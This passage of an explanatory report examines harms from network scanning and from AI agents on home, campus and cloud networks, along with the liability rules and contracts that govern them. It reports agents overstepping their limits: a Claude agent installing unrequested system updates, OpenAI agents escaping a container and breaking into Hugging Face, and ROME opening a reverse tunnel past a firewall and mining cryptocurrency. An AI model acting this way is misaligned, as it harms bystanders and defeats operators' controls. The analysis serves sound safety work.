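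Some printers print anything that arrives on port 9100, including a scanner's attempts to identify the service running there. *Service and Version Detection*, part of the manual for the popular scanner Nmap, explains that the program skips this port by default because probing it can print dozens of pages of web requests and binary data. This precaution doesn't always work. On Nmap's issue tracker, one user reported that a printer produced about 70 pages or more during a scan, and blamed a range of other ports that the printer treated the same way.

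There is less evidence about medical devices. The security company Rapid7 (2019) advised hospitals new to scanning against sweeping the whole network before they can recognise the devices on it. That advice is sensible given the factory accidents, but it is a precaution, not a report of a device failing.

Even an experienced team can cause damage with a valid probe. Censys once sent one that complied fully with the relevant protocol but triggered a bug in some Juniper routers, which adversely affected many devices. Censys stopped scanning, worked with Juniper while it patched the routers, and then slowly resumed. The repair was easier because the people running the scan knew what they had sent and could stop sending it, whereas the operator of an agent may not know that a scan has taken place.

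### Time spent on false alarms

Scans more often take up people's time. Durumeric, Wustrow and Halderman ran about 200 internet-wide scans over a year and heard from 145 recipients. That is about one for every five billion probes, if each scan covered the full public address space. Small and medium-sized businesses sent 41 of the messages and home users sent 38. Most people either warned the researchers' university that its machines might be infected or politely asked it to exclude them from future scans. Fifteen threatened legal action or a retaliatory attack, and in two cases somebody flooded the university's network with traffic.

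The team excluded the networks of 91 organisations and individuals from later scans. These networks covered 3,753,899 addresses, or 0.11% of the public IPv4 internet, and requests from two internet providers accounted for about half of those addresses. By 2014, the researchers had received 208 requests and excluded 0.15% of addresses. Censys scans far more heavily, at about 26.5 million probes a second, yet its 2025 paper reports exclusions for only 39 organisations, covering 0.03% of addresses. All four organisations that asked it to exclude blocks of 65,536 addresses or more were universities.

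The fall in requests may mean that network owners have become used to scans, but the figures are not directly comparable. Censys requires proof that the person asking controls the addresses, and its exclusions expire after a year. Many owners also cannot work out whom to ask. *Please Stop Knocking on My Door* (Kasama, Endo and colleagues, 2025) identified 46 organisations that scan the internet. Nearly 70% of the scanners that appeared to be conducting surveys did not reveal who they were, and about half of those that could be identified had no effective way to opt out. One researcher interviewed for *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement* (2025) said that most scanners' addresses lack proper contact details in the public register.

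Complaints are a poor measure of the work that scans cause, because an administrator may spend an afternoon on a suspicious log entry, decide that it was nothing and never complain. In their 2024 review, Durumeric and colleagues warn that some harmless attempts to identify a remote-login service appear in the target's logs as failed logins. The administrator then has to consider whether somebody was guessing passwords.

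Scanners can reduce such alarms by making their traffic less conspicuous, but that makes it harder for owners to notice the scans. For its largest surveys, the Michigan team spread each scan over 12 hours and 64 source addresses. It acknowledged that it was difficult to avoid wasting administrators' time without hiding the scans from those who would want to know about them.

### Exposure of information

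A scan can also expose information without disturbing a machine or alarming anyone. It produces a list of systems and what they run, which is as useful to attackers as to defenders. In October 2024, Censys found control screens for water systems in 268 US towns and cities that anyone on the internet could operate without logging in. An attacker with the same list could have interfered with the water supply. The US Environmental Protection Agency and state officials helped the utilities take more than 97% of the screens offline. Durumeric and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have used scan databases to find vulnerable systems, and Censys now limits what different users can see.

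Some services depend on being hard to find. Tor, a network that hides its users' identities, has unlisted entry points called bridges for people whose governments block the public ones. The Michigan team's 2013 scans found between 79% and 86% of the bridges then allocated. The scans did the bridges no technical harm, but a government that ran the same scans could have blocked the bridges it found and cut off the people who relied on them.

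An agent's scan results end up in its transcript. An operator who discovers an unplanned scan also has a record of strangers' systems, possibly including their weaknesses. Publishing the transcript carelessly can expose those strangers again.

### Is a scan harmless?

The strongest argument that scans are harmless is that a public machine already receives thousands of probes a day, so one more 40-byte packet makes no practical difference to it. Its owner has to secure it against criminals' scans anyway. Defenders benefit from scanning too, as the water systems show. The 2024 ZMap review counted 307 research papers based directly on the program's data, some of which led to large-scale warnings to the owners of vulnerable systems. Microsoft uses its own scans to help customers find their internet-facing devices.

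But the comparison with background traffic works only for public addresses. Little of that traffic reaches devices on a home or factory network, so an agent inside that network may be the first to probe them. All three of Duggan's accidents happened on internal networks. Scanning helps defenders only if someone publishes the results or warns the owners, and an agent that scans strangers' systems while looking for a hidden string does neither.

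The people affected by scans also have no say in them. The Michigan team recognised that it could not ask every owner for permission in advance. Website owners can post a standard file to ask search engines to stay away, but there is no equivalent for internet addresses. An owner can only object after a scan, to each scanner separately, and only if they can identify the scanner.

A single correctly formed probe to a public address can fairly be called harmless, whatever its legal status. But scanning an unfamiliar local network can harm the systems on it, particularly if the scan tries to identify every service as well as find open ports.

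### How an agent's scan differs from a researcher's

Researchers who follow good practice decide what to scan before they start, and they test the probe on their own machines. An agent can choose its targets during a run, for reasons its operator never considered. Anthropic's research model searched the addresses around a target it had lost. This kind of search concentrates traffic on neighbouring systems, whereas ZMap scans addresses in a shuffled order meant to spread the traffic out.

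Careful researchers also explain their scans to the people whose systems they probe. Georgia Tech's *Opt-Out Page*, hosted on one of the university's scanning machines, states that the machine is used for research and gives an email address for exclusion requests. Someone who traces an agent's probe is more likely to find a cloud company or a household's internet provider than an explanation like this. Many survey scanners are anonymous too, so this sets agents apart from good research practice more than from scanning in general.

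An agent has no exclusion list unless its operator provides one, so it may scan organisations that have asked Censys not to scan them. A complaint about one run will not affect the next unless the operator changes the agent's instructions or, more reliably, blocks the complainant's addresses on the network.

Existing studies also provide little evidence of how often agents scan strangers' systems. Griffioen and colleagues counted a scan only if it reached at least 100 addresses in their telescope. If an agent probed 9,000 public addresses at random, on average fewer than one probe would reach that telescope. The telescopes in *A Multi-Cloud View of Internet Background Radiation* (2026) range in size from 336 addresses to more than 10 million, so they require different thresholds. All of these telescopes could miss a small scan of one company's neighbours.

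The most important difference between a research scan and an agent's scan is what can happen afterwards. The Michigan team wrote that researchers should not exploit weaknesses or access protected resources, and Censys says it never tries to get past a login or reach devices behind a router. An agent on a hacking task has the tools and a reason to go further, and Anthropic's research model did so within a single run. An administrator could reasonably have dismissed almost any other scan that day as background noise, but one who dismissed the model's first probe would have had very little time to correct the mistake.

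## Agents on home and campus networks

An agent run on a laptop at home or in a student residence usually shares a network with other people's devices. More people are now running agents this way. OpenClaw, a free agent program that runs on its user's own computer, has spread quickly since its release in November 2025 (Krebs on Security, 2026). Any task that leads an agent to look around the network can affect the other people on it, even if the task doesn't involve hacking.

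### What an agent can reach inside a home

Home devices are often poorly secured, but the router shields them from much of the risk by dropping unrequested messages from the internet. Giotsas and Fayed note that address sharing by internet providers incidentally protects vulnerable devices in the same way. Neither barrier stops an agent on a laptop inside the home network from reaching these devices.

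An agent can easily find the devices on a local network. Printers, speakers and storage drives often announce themselves so that phones can connect to them, and the agent can read these announcements or scan the whole network within seconds. A storage drive may let every device in the home read and delete its files. A camera may still have its default password, in which case the agent can see anyone in the room. An agent that changes the wrong setting on the router can disconnect everyone.

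An agent can often log in to shared devices with passwords the laptop's owner has saved. A capable model may get in without them. AInauten's *I Let an AI Agent Hack All My Gadgets* summarises a test in which a journalist removed the safeguards from an open model, which then found weaknesses in the journalist's household devices and got into a PC. AInauten adds that someone would still have to check which of the weaknesses were really exploitable.

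### An agent that went on working

In 2024 Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research group Redwood Research, wanted to connect to his desktop computer but did not know its local address. He asked an agent, a version of Claude that could run commands and read the results, to find the computer on his network that accepted remote logins and log in under his username. He then walked away and forgot about the agent.

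When Shlegeris came back ten minutes later, the agent had found the desktop, logged in and carried on. It installed updates he had not asked for, including one to the core of the operating system, and damaged the program that starts the computer. Neowin's *Rogue AI goes admin mode* quotes Shlegeris as saying he "was amused enough to just let it continue". After a restart, the desktop no longer worked.

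Shlegeris's request covered the search and the login but not the updates. He owned the desktop, so the loss fell on him rather than on a third party.

If the desktop had belonged to a housemate, the login would probably have failed, because Shlegeris would have had no account on it. The greater risk is a shared machine, such as a film server on which every housemate has an account. An agent could log in with a valid password and make the same changes, even though the server's owner had agreed only to let housemates watch films, not to let them replace the operating system's core. The owner might also struggle to work out what had happened, because the record of the agent's commands would be on someone else's laptop.

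The decision to let the agent continue would also be harder to excuse. Until then, the operator could say that the agent had surprised him, but if he watched it alter a housemate's computer and left it running, he would be choosing to let the harm continue.

The wording of a request also matters in a shared home. Shlegeris described the computer as one that accepted remote logins and did not give its address. If two computers in a flat fit that description, the agent has to guess or try both. Many everyday requests, such as "find the printer" or "back up the drive", are ambiguous in the same way.

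### When many people share an address

An agent can also harm people it never contacts. If a website blocks the agent's address, everyone who shares that address is blocked too. When a provider puts many households behind one address, which is called carrier-grade address sharing, the block can affect all of them. If the provider suspends the account, the whole household loses its connection, including a flatmate who works from home.

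For Cloudflare's study of this practice, published in 2025, Giotsas and Fayed first had to identify the shared addresses, because providers do not disclose them. To collect examples, they traced the route of test messages from more than 9,000 measuring devices around the world, looking for signs of a second layer of address translation beyond the home router. They also searched the names that providers give their addresses for terms such as "cgnat". To tell this kind of sharing from VPNs, which people knowingly use to send their traffic through another address, they subscribed to several VPNs and noted the addresses they received.

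This produced over 200,000 carrier-shared addresses, 180,000 addresses belonging to VPNs and similar services, and close to 900,000 addresses that were not shared on a large scale. A classifier trained on 70% of the examples was right 98% of the time on the rest. It relied mostly on variety, since a thousand people use more kinds of device and visit more unrelated sites than one very busy machine.

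Websites limited traffic from the shared addresses more often, even though automated requests made up a smaller share of it on average (7%, against 13.1% for the other addresses). Cloudflare's detection of automated traffic was not biased against the shared addresses.

The 98% figure may be too high for providers whose networks lack the clues that the researchers used to collect their examples. The study also measured ordinary limits on traffic, so it does not show how often one person's misconduct gets a shared address blocked. Ofcom, the British telecoms regulator, warned in 2015 that blacklisting such an address for spam could affect all of a provider's subscribers.

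The number of bystanders varies by region. Organisations in North America and Europe received most of the large blocks of IP addresses decades ago, and providers in much of Africa and in Central and Southeast Asia now rely heavily on sharing addresses among users. African providers also put more users behind each address, so the same mistake by an agent is likely to cut off more people in Lagos than in Chicago.

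A provider can respond to abuse with less harm to other users than a website can. The website sees only the shared address, so it has to block everyone behind it or nobody. The provider may be able to identify the responsible subscriber and suspend only that account, but only if the complaint contains enough information.

### Following a complaint back to the operator

If an agent in a British student's room scans a company's network overnight, the company's administrator can find the source address in a log and use the public register for the region to trace it to Janet, the network that connects British universities. In *Reporting abuse originating from Janet*, Jisc, which runs the network, asks people to leave out threats and to include the source and destination addresses, the port, the start and end times with the time zone, the number of events and a sample of the log.

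Jisc's response team acknowledges the report and contacts the university. Jisc says the team is on call until midnight on weekdays, so a complaint sent at two in the morning may wait while the agent continues. University staff use address translation records to find the machine and, if necessary, login records to find its user. Jisc's *Port and address scanning* says they must stop the scan as soon as they can and should remove the machine from the network if possible.

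The company may never learn any of this. Jisc does not normally update the person who complained, although it invites them to write again if the abuse continues. The complaint process is enough to stop a scan, but a company that wants to know what the agent copied needs to ask the operator, and the process may not put them in touch.

The staff who find the machine may also misdiagnose the problem. Jisc advises them to treat an outgoing scan as they would a worm or virus, because malicious software is nearly always the cause. Under Colorado State University's *3 strike policy on the university network*, a student who commits a first offence loses access to the housing network and pays $45 for a check that clears the computer of viruses, spyware and file-sharing programs. An agent program is none of these, so the computer could pass the check, regain its connection and scan the same company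 the next evening.

Home connections make tracing harder. A provider could once find a customer from just the address in the company's log. *Logging Recommendations for Internet-Facing Servers* (Durand, Gashinsky and colleagues, 2011) explained that this no longer worked because customers shared addresses, and recommended that servers also record the port the connection came from and the time to the nearest second. Few servers followed the advice. *Approaches to Address the Availability of Information in Criminal Investigations* (O'Reilly, 2018) reviewed common server software and found only one type that recorded the port by default. It also cites a survey in which 90% of respondents regularly had trouble attributing crimes because of carrier-grade address sharing.

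Providers could solve part of the problem by recording the destination of every connection, which would make the port matter less. O'Reilly cites an estimate of 150 megabytes of records per subscriber per month, or 150 terabytes for a provider with a million subscribers. These records would not distinguish between two customers who visited a popular website at the same moment. They would work better for an agent's scan of a small company, which few other customers are likely to contact in the same second. They would also give the provider a list of every site each customer uses.

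The provider must still have its records when the complaint arrives. O'Reilly wrote that national laws usually require providers to keep them, for periods that differ between countries. The European Commission had planned to propose common EU rules by mid-2026, but EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, called the prospects more uncertain after at least one influential member state expressed reservations. Jisc suggests that a week is long enough for universities to keep the address-translation records used to trace a scan, and that they should then destroy them. This protects students' privacy and suits a scan that someone notices at once, but the records would have been gone by the time Anthropic's January incident came to light in September.

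When the records are incomplete, investigators may look at everyone who shares the address. Muffett's *CGNAT frustrates all IP address-based technologies* quotes the Dutch internet registry SIDN as saying that, according to Europol, investigations often examine and tap far more people's connections than necessary. An agent's operator can therefore bring police attention to strangers who use the same provider.

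Even a complete provider record identifies only the account holder. A typical home router keeps little or no record of which device opened which connection, and a family or a group of flatmates usually shares one Wi-Fi password, so the account holder has to ask who was running an agent at the time. If the operator has deleted the transcript or doesn't know about the scan, nobody may be able to answer.

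### What universities allow

Universities differ on whether anyone can authorise a student to scan a network. Towson University's *ResNet Acceptable Use Standard*, which covers its residences in Maryland, bans port scanners and other probing software, even for class assignments. Professors may suggest ways to do such work elsewhere. East Carolina University's *Network Scanning Guideline* lets someone scan a system on another person's behalf with written permission, signed and dated by the system's owner or administrator. The permission must specify a time period, and any further scanning needs separate approval.

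Under the University of British Columbia's *Policy* on scanning, a student found scanning the university or the internet loses their residence connection until they disable the program. One reason given is that other sites would otherwise blacklist the university's addresses, which could block other users across the campus.

East Carolina's rule is the best suited to agents, although it dates from 2003. The student must first get permission from the owner of the affected system, and both must specify the system and the period. An operator can meet those terms only by restricting the agent to that system, because an agent that chooses its own targets will soon go beyond what the owner permitted. Towson's ban is easier to enforce, but it moves security coursework to places with less supervision. A student who is barred from scanning a practice machine on campus might do it from a shared flat,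 where nobody will notice if the agent reaches other machines.

Rules on student-run servers matter because an agent acts as a server when it waits for instructions from its owner's phone or shares files for another machine to fetch. Towson bans servers of any kind in its residences. Under its milder *Server Restrictions*, Georgetown University blocks outside access to servers in its residence halls but does not block connections within the campus. Students with an academic need can request an exception. The block would keep outsiders from taking over a carelessly configured agent, but it would not protect other students on campus from the agent.

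Some universities now have rules that name specific agents. In May, the University of Helsinki (2026) banned OpenClaw and similar programs from the computers it manages, after finding that people had already installed them. It reported no damage. Researchers may apply to a dean for permission, and must then isolate the agent, give it dedicated accounts with limited rights, and use only open or synthetic data. The Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) adopted a broader rule in March. Its *Beware of agentic AI security risks* (2026) tells users not to install OpenClaw on any machine connected to the campus network. The CUHK rule protects other people on the network better, because an agent on a student's own laptop can scan their devices as easily as one on a university computer can. Helsinki's conditions are the better model for work that a university wants to allow.

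### Student, supervisor, IT department and university

The student who starts the agent sets its task and is usually the only person who could be watching it. Towson holds residents responsible for everything that originates from their computers. The University of Iowa holds students responsible for all activity from their residence connection, and they must take reasonable precautions against unauthorised use. Neither rule makes an exception for a program that acts unexpectedly.

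A supervisor who sets the work has a different share of the responsibility. The supervisor knows before the student does if an assignment calls for scanning or breaking into a practice machine, and can arrange an isolated network and written permission in advance. Few first-year students would think to ask for either. If the project is research, an ethics board may also have a role. Towson's wording allows the student to be left to find a suitable network, which gives the hardest technical decision to the person with the least experience.

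The IT department can see and stop traffic that the student and supervisor miss, though it can't reasonably judge whether each student's agent has a sensible task. Jisc recommends that universities consider blocking outgoing traffic by default and allowing only the kinds they need, as many already do with incoming traffic. The department must keep records linking each address to a person, and must give Jisc an up-to-date contact for complaints.

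The university then has to decide who may approve exceptions, and it has to pay for a safe place to run agents. *College network policies*, from Churchill College, Cambridge, acknowledges that the college has to accept some responsibility to monitor its networks, take reasonable steps against illegal activity and identify the machines involved. A university that bans agents without offering a test network has done only part of this job, because its students and researchers will still want to use agents.

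### When someone else used the connection

*Tobias Mc Fadden v Sony Music Entertainment Germany GmbH* (2016), decided by the EU's Court of Justice, is the best-known European ruling on whether an account holder has to pay for what somebody else did over the connection. Mc Fadden sold and leased lighting and sound systems in Germany and offered free Wi-Fi without a password to attract customers. Somebody used it to put a music recording online illegally. Sony Music sought damages, and the German court considered holding Mc Fadden indirectly liable because he had not secured the network.

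The Court of Justice ruled that he did not owe damages. EU law protects a business that provides a connection if it does not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or change its contents. The copyright owner could not recover the legal costs of a damages claim from him either. But a national court could order him to prevent further infringements or face a fine, and the owner could recover the costs of obtaining that order.

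The Court then considered three measures that such an order could require. It rejected monitoring all traffic, because EU law forbids a general duty to monitor, and closing the connection, which it found too severe. It accepted a password, provided that users had to reveal their identity to get it. That condition would help a bystander trace an agent. Universities with individual logins already meet it, but a café that displays its password to everyone does not.

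The protection Mc Fadden received does not clearly extend to households. The Court treated his Wi-Fi as a commercial service because he offered it to advertise his business, and a parent who shares a connection with a lodger may not be providing a commercial service. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had held in 2010 that a private person could be indirectly liable for copyright infringement after leaving Wi-Fi without a password.

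The dispute also concerned copyright, and a break-in by an agent raises different questions. The exemption might extend beyond copyright, since the judgment quotes an EU directive that describes these rules as also covering defamation, misleading advertising and trade marks. The EU's Digital Services Act now contains essentially the same exemption. But it covers liability "for the information transmitted", and a court would have to decide whether that includes damage to somebody's computer. The exemption does not protect an account holder who runs the agent, because that person started the transmission.

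Blaming another member of the household is not a complete defence either. In the CJEU's *Bastei Lübbe GmbH & Co. KG v Michael Strotzer* (2018), a publisher sued the owner of an internet connection through which someone had shared an audiobook. Strotzer denied sharing it and said that the parents he lived with also had access to the connection. SCL's *German File-sharing Defence Undermined in CJEU Judgment* (2018) notes that he gave no details of when or how they used it. The Court ruled that naming a relative who might have had access was not enough to escape liability. Copyright owners must have an effective remedy, or a way for a court to order disclosure of the necessary information. By analogy, an account holder in Europe who says only that a flatmate sometimes runs agents might not escape liability, although the ruling again dealt only with copyright.

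University rules can be stricter than these judgments, because students accept them as a condition of using the network. Towson holds its residents responsible for what their guests do. If a guest's agent scans a company's network, the student could therefore lose network access and face discipline, even if no court would make the student pay the company.

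## Agents on cloud networks and the separation of customers

Moving an agent from a laptop to a rented cloud machine takes it off the local network that its operator shares with flatmates or students. In the cloud, tenant isolation is meant to keep the agent out of other customers' systems. If the agent harms somebody anyway, the fault may lie in the provider's isolation, in a security gap that another customer left open, or in the operator's own account.

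### How providers keep customers apart

Cloud providers usually begin separating customers with virtual machines. A program called a hypervisor divides one physical computer into several simulated ones, each with its own operating system, and stops them from reading one another's memory and disks. If the hypervisor or the processor has a flaw, one customer may be able to read another's data.

A container is a lighter enclosure for a program and its files. All the containers on a machine share one kernel, the core of the operating system, so a kernel flaw can weaken all of them. OpenAI used containers to separate its own test runs. It reported that on 19 July 2026, agents used a recently published kernel flaw to get out of a container and take control of the machine underneath, then moved into connected systems. The company afterwards required all work in that environment to run inside small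 virtual machines.

Network rules determine which machines may exchange traffic. A rule can be too broad, and even a strict one fails if an agent can send its traffic through a service that the rule allows. For example, OpenAI's outbound control blocked a direct connection to the internet but not an indirect one through the company's internal software service.

Identity permissions determine which people and programs may read or change which data. They are especially important in services such as databases, where one shared program may handle requests from thousands of customers. That program needs broad permissions, and an attacker may be able to trick it into using them on the attacker's behalf. Engineers call a program tricked in this way a confused deputy. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Apigee Cross-Tenant Data Exfiltration via Confused Deputy* describes one in Apigee, a Google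 service that manages traffic between applications. An attacker could use Apigee's analytics accounts to read other customers' files. Amiad, a researcher at Focal Security, also reported an Apigee flaw that let an attacker read and change other customers' data.

### When the provider's isolation fails

Focal Security defines a cross-tenant vulnerability as a flaw in the provider's shared infrastructure that breaches the separation between customers. A well-known example is ChaosDB, a vulnerability in Microsoft's Azure database service Cosmos DB, which the security company Wiz disclosed in August 2021. According to InfoQ (2021), an attacker could obtain other customers' primary keys and use them to read, change and delete those customers' data from anywhere on the internet.

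BetaNews' *Microsoft Azure found to have the 'worst cloud vulnerability you can imagine'* quotes Wiz as saying it had gained "complete unrestricted access" to the databases of several thousand customers. Microsoft said that no one, including the researchers, had accessed customer data through the flaw. Both statements can be true, because Wiz was describing what the keys made possible. Microsoft turned off the faulty feature and emailed the affected customers, advising them to change their keys.

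The following month, researchers at Palo Alto Networks disclosed Azurescape, a flaw in a different Azure service. The flaw let a customer break out of their own container and take control of other customers' containers.

Four years after ChaosDB, Wiz found another way into Cosmos DB. The service turned some customers' queries into program code and ran it under incomplete restrictions. Wiz sent queries to its own database that ran commands on a gateway handling requests for many customers. Wiz's *CosmosEscape* explains that the gateway had to be able to open customers' databases, although it did not store them. Credentials on the gateway could be used to obtain a single key that could retrieve the primary key of any account in the service.

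The same master key opened a directory of accounts, so an attacker could have looked up a particular company and then accessed its data. Databases that customers had closed to the public internet were exposed too, because the compromised gateway also enforced those network restrictions. Microsoft keeps data from Teams, Copilot and its login service in Cosmos DB, and Wiz thinks those databases were potentially accessible as well.

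Wiz reports that it queried its own database and tried to find out how the gateway fetched the key for Wiz's own account. Careful researchers use this approach to show that a barrier has failed without reading what is behind it. The evidence that nobody went further comes from Microsoft, which reviewed access logs that outsiders cannot check and found no unauthorised activity apart from Wiz's tests.

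Microsoft blocked the entry point within 48 hours of Wiz's report in November 2025. Replacing the underlying design took until July 2026, and the two companies kept the flaw private until the end of that month. Earlier publication might have helped attackers find a similar route, but the delay left customers unaware for eight months that a stranger could have read their databases. Customers could have done little about it, since the fault lay entirely in Microsoft's systems.

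Wiz recommends that providers put at least one strong barrier around any place where customers' code runs, and treat everything inside that barrier as if the customer controlled it. The Cosmos DB gateway ran customers' queries close to a route to the master key, so one failure exposed the whole service.

No agent misbehaved in either Cosmos DB case, but agents make such flaws more dangerous. An early version of Wiz's AI vulnerability researcher assisted with CosmosEscape. The first clue was an odd error message, which an agent debugging a database might also investigate. Wiz reported the key to Microsoft, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face used the credentials they found to get further in. An agent that used the Cosmos DB key the same way could have harmed thousands of companies from one customer's account.

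### An open application on Modal

The exposed application that OpenAI's agents used as a base for the attack on Hugging Face belonged to a customer of Modal, which rents out cloud machines for running code. The application did not require a login.

Modal wrote in *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* that the agents' code stayed inside the customer's own container and did not affect other customers' work. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, was blunter in Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026): "Their code had a vulnerability that was exploited." Modal has an obvious interest in that account. OpenAI's technical report agrees with it, but relies partly on Modal's own assurance that the platform was not compromised.

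Modal's barriers kept the agents away from other customers, but they could not protect Hugging Face because the container could still contact outside systems. The agents used the container to send requests with stolen credentials, forward traffic and publish what they had collected. They also connected it to Hugging Face's private network.

Modal says that open access is never its default setting. It advises customers to require a login for anything on the public internet, limit outgoing traffic to what the application needs and distrust any code that users submit. The customer could have prevented the takeover by requiring a login, and could have made the container much less useful to the agents by limiting outgoing traffic. Modal apparently does not impose a tight limit on everyone's outgoing traffic, since it recommends that customers restrict it themselves. A stricter default would protect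 bystanders even when customers are careless, but it would also break many legitimate applications until their owners listed the addresses those applications needed.

Nobody has publicly established who this customer was. Axios cited a source who linked the application to CyberGym, the project behind the test that OpenAI's agents were trying to solve. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face corrected its report on 30 July to state that an unknown third party had set up the application and labelled it CyberGym. The official CyberGym software does not include the entry point that the agents used. Naming the owner of a hijacked machine too early can therefore harm another third party, as it did when CyberGym's maintainers faced suspicion because somebody else had used the project's name.

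The agents harmed the customer, but the customer also made it easier for them to harm others, which could reduce any damages it claims in negligence.

### The ROME agent and its own account

An agent can also cause trouble using only the account its operator gave it. A team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba trained a model called ROME for software work, partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and receives rewards for success. The team's paper, *Let It Flow*, describes what went wrong.

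*Let It Flow* (2025) reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from servers used to train an AI agent. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach systems on the internal network, and some like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfigured outbound control or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular times, and the firewall's timestamps matched training episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.

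In one episode, the agent opened a reverse tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. An outside machine can send commands back through such a tunnel, and a firewall that blocks only incoming traffic does not stop it because the connection starts from the inside. The agent also mined cryptocurrency on processors that the team was paying to use for training. No one had prompted the agent to do either, and its tasks did not require it.

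The team believes this behaviour arose from the training, as a side effect of letting the agent use tools freely in pursuit of rewards. Its records are good evidence that the agent's actions set off the traffic, but weaker evidence of why. The team built many of its tasks from public code in more than 20,000 repositories, and a malicious package in one of them could start a miner when an agent ran it. The published account does not rule this out, and neither the researchers nor Alibaba immediately responded to questions for Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

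The developer suffered most of the known harm, in lost computing time, larger bills and possible legal trouble. The team named no outside victim, but it did not identify the internal systems that the agent had probed or the owner of the address at the other end of the tunnel, so one is hard to rule out.

The team tightened the agent's restrictions. It also planted security traps in ordinary tasks, such as a shortcut through a protected system file, and prepared examples of safe behaviour for later training. The tighter restrictions protect bystanders more directly because they work even if the training fails.

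The firewall detected the problem before the team noticed anything unusual in the training results. Records of the agent's tool use might not have shown it. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) considers a scheme that compares such records with limits promised in advance. Under this scheme, a list of permitted destinations could have exposed the tunnel if the agent had opened it with a tool that logged the address. The scheme would not have detected a tunnel opened by a typed command, or the mining, unless the agent had also started that through a logged tool.

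Alibaba was unusually well placed to investigate because its cloud business ran the firewall and a team affiliated with the company ran the training. A small company renting the same machines might not have learned of the mining until it received its bill.

### The shared responsibility model

Cloud companies divide security work between themselves and their customers under the shared responsibility model. In its *Shared Responsibility Model*, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, is responsible for "security of the cloud", which covers the buildings, the hardware and the software that separates virtual machines. Customers are responsible for "security in the cloud", including their applications, their data and their machines' firewall settings.

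The division of security work between AWS and the customer depends on the service. A customer who rents a plain virtual machine has to update its operating system and configure its firewall. If the customer rents a managed database instead, AWS maintains the operating system, and the customer mainly has to decide who may use the data.

CosmosEscape set off an argument among Microsoft's customers about the shared responsibility model. One commenter quoted by InfoQ (2026) complained that such a flaw appears in no diagram of the model, because customers could have done nothing to prevent it. Another replied that this was exactly why it was the provider's responsibility. The second commenter is right about who is responsible, but the first was pointing to a practical difficulty. Customers cannot inspect the provider's side and may learn of a failure only after it has been repaired.

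Under the same division of responsibility, the owner of the open application on Modal had to secure it. ROME's tunnel and mining were mostly the operator's responsibility, although the provider's firewall detected them.

The model is less helpful to people outside the cloud, because it divides up the work of protecting a customer's systems and data but makes no one responsible for protecting outsiders from that customer. An operator could install every update, guard every password and meet every duty on AWS's list while running an agent that scans a hospital's network. In that situation, the contract matters more than the model.

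### What the contracts require

AWS lets customers test the security of their own infrastructure on listed services without prior approval, but its *Vulnerability Reporting* page does not extend this permission to anyone else's systems. Guidance quoted on AWS re:Post, the company's question-and-answer site, prohibits testing AWS's own services or any AWS infrastructure outside the customer's account. Microsoft and Google have long had similar rules, which let customers test what they rent but say they must not interfere with other customers.

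An agent can break these rules during an otherwise permitted test. If it loses its practice target and tries the neighbouring address, it may be attacking another customer whose machine looks much the same. AWS holds anyone testing Amazon Connect, its call-centre service, responsible for damage to AWS, other customers and outsiders, whether or not it approved the test.

The main agreement, which AWS (2026) last updated in June, is broader still and makes customers responsible for all activities under their accounts, whether or not they authorised them, except to the extent that AWS's own breach of the agreement caused the activity. An operator therefore gains little in a dispute with AWS by showing that the agent acted against instructions. The exception may not help much even when isolation fails, because AWS promises only "reasonable and appropriate measures" to help customers secure their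 content, and a previously unknown flaw does not prove that AWS broke that promise.

AWS may suspend an account immediately, on notice, if it reasonably decides that the customer's use threatens the security of any third party or could harm another customer's systems. Google can also suspend a customer whose use it reasonably believes poses a risk to a third party, according to the contract wording in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*. For other breaches of its acceptable-use policy, Google gives the customer 24 hours to fix the problem. That deadline suits a misconfigured website better than an agent, which can spread through a network in less time. OpenAI's agents went from one Hugging Face server to administrative control over several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

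ConductAtlas, a service that tracks contract changes, reports that the Google Cloud terms of 12 October 2026 apply Google's restrictions on use to "AI Agents" by name. A language model wrote ConductAtlas's summary. The restrictions forbid cryptocurrency mining without Google's approval, so a customer whose agent behaved like ROME could be in breach. The definition of "AI Agent" is in a separate document, and the change may cover only agents that customers run through Google's own products. The general restrictions would still apply to any other agent on a Google machine.

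Both companies also require customers to indemnify them, which means covering the company's losses from a claim. If a bystander sues AWS over an agent, the customer who ran the agent must pay for AWS's defence and any damages AWS owes. The customer must also reimburse AWS for staff time spent answering a related court demand for documents. Google's customers must similarly indemnify it for claims arising from breaches of its acceptable-use policy.

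Under AWS's terms, an account holder is also responsible for what a third party does with the account. A customer like the Modal customer, whose machine an agent had hijacked, could therefore have to cover the provider's losses if the agent's next victim brought a claim, and then try to recover the money from the agent's operator.

The limits on damages favour the provider in these cases. AWS's agreement caps what either side can owe the other at the amount the customer paid for the service over the previous 12 months, and it excludes lost profits. A small firm that pays $200 a month for a database could recover at most $2,400 if an isolation failure cost it $100,000 in repairs. The cap does not apply to the customer's indemnity, so a student who rents one cheap machine has, on paper, promised to cover an unlimited sum. For customers in the European Union, AWS gives up both the cap and the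 indemnity where its own gross negligence or wilful misconduct caused the loss.

### Where the contracts leave a bystander

The AWS agreement expressly gives no rights to outsiders, except that its indemnity protects people and companies connected with AWS. A bystander therefore cannot enforce the ban on harmful use, although the ban exists partly to protect bystanders. They can use AWS's abuse form to ask it to act, and AWS may then suspend the account, but the contract does not oblige it to.

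The indemnity reimburses AWS only for claims that somebody brings against AWS, so it does not pay the bystander directly either. If the bystander sues the operator instead, which is the more natural choice, the indemnity does not apply. It also gives AWS less reason to worry about claims against itself, provided the customer can afford to pay.

Bystanders may have trouble finding out what happened. AWS promises customers not to disclose their content to third parties unless the law or a binding order requires it. This protects every customer's privacy, including that of customers who are themselves victims. But the agent's transcript and any files it copied may be in the operator's account, and a person whose files were copied cannot get them from AWS just by asking. AWS normally leaves a departing customer's files in place for 30 days, but it makes no such promise when it terminates an account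 for cause. If a bystander's complaint leads AWS to terminate the operator's account, the evidence could be lost.

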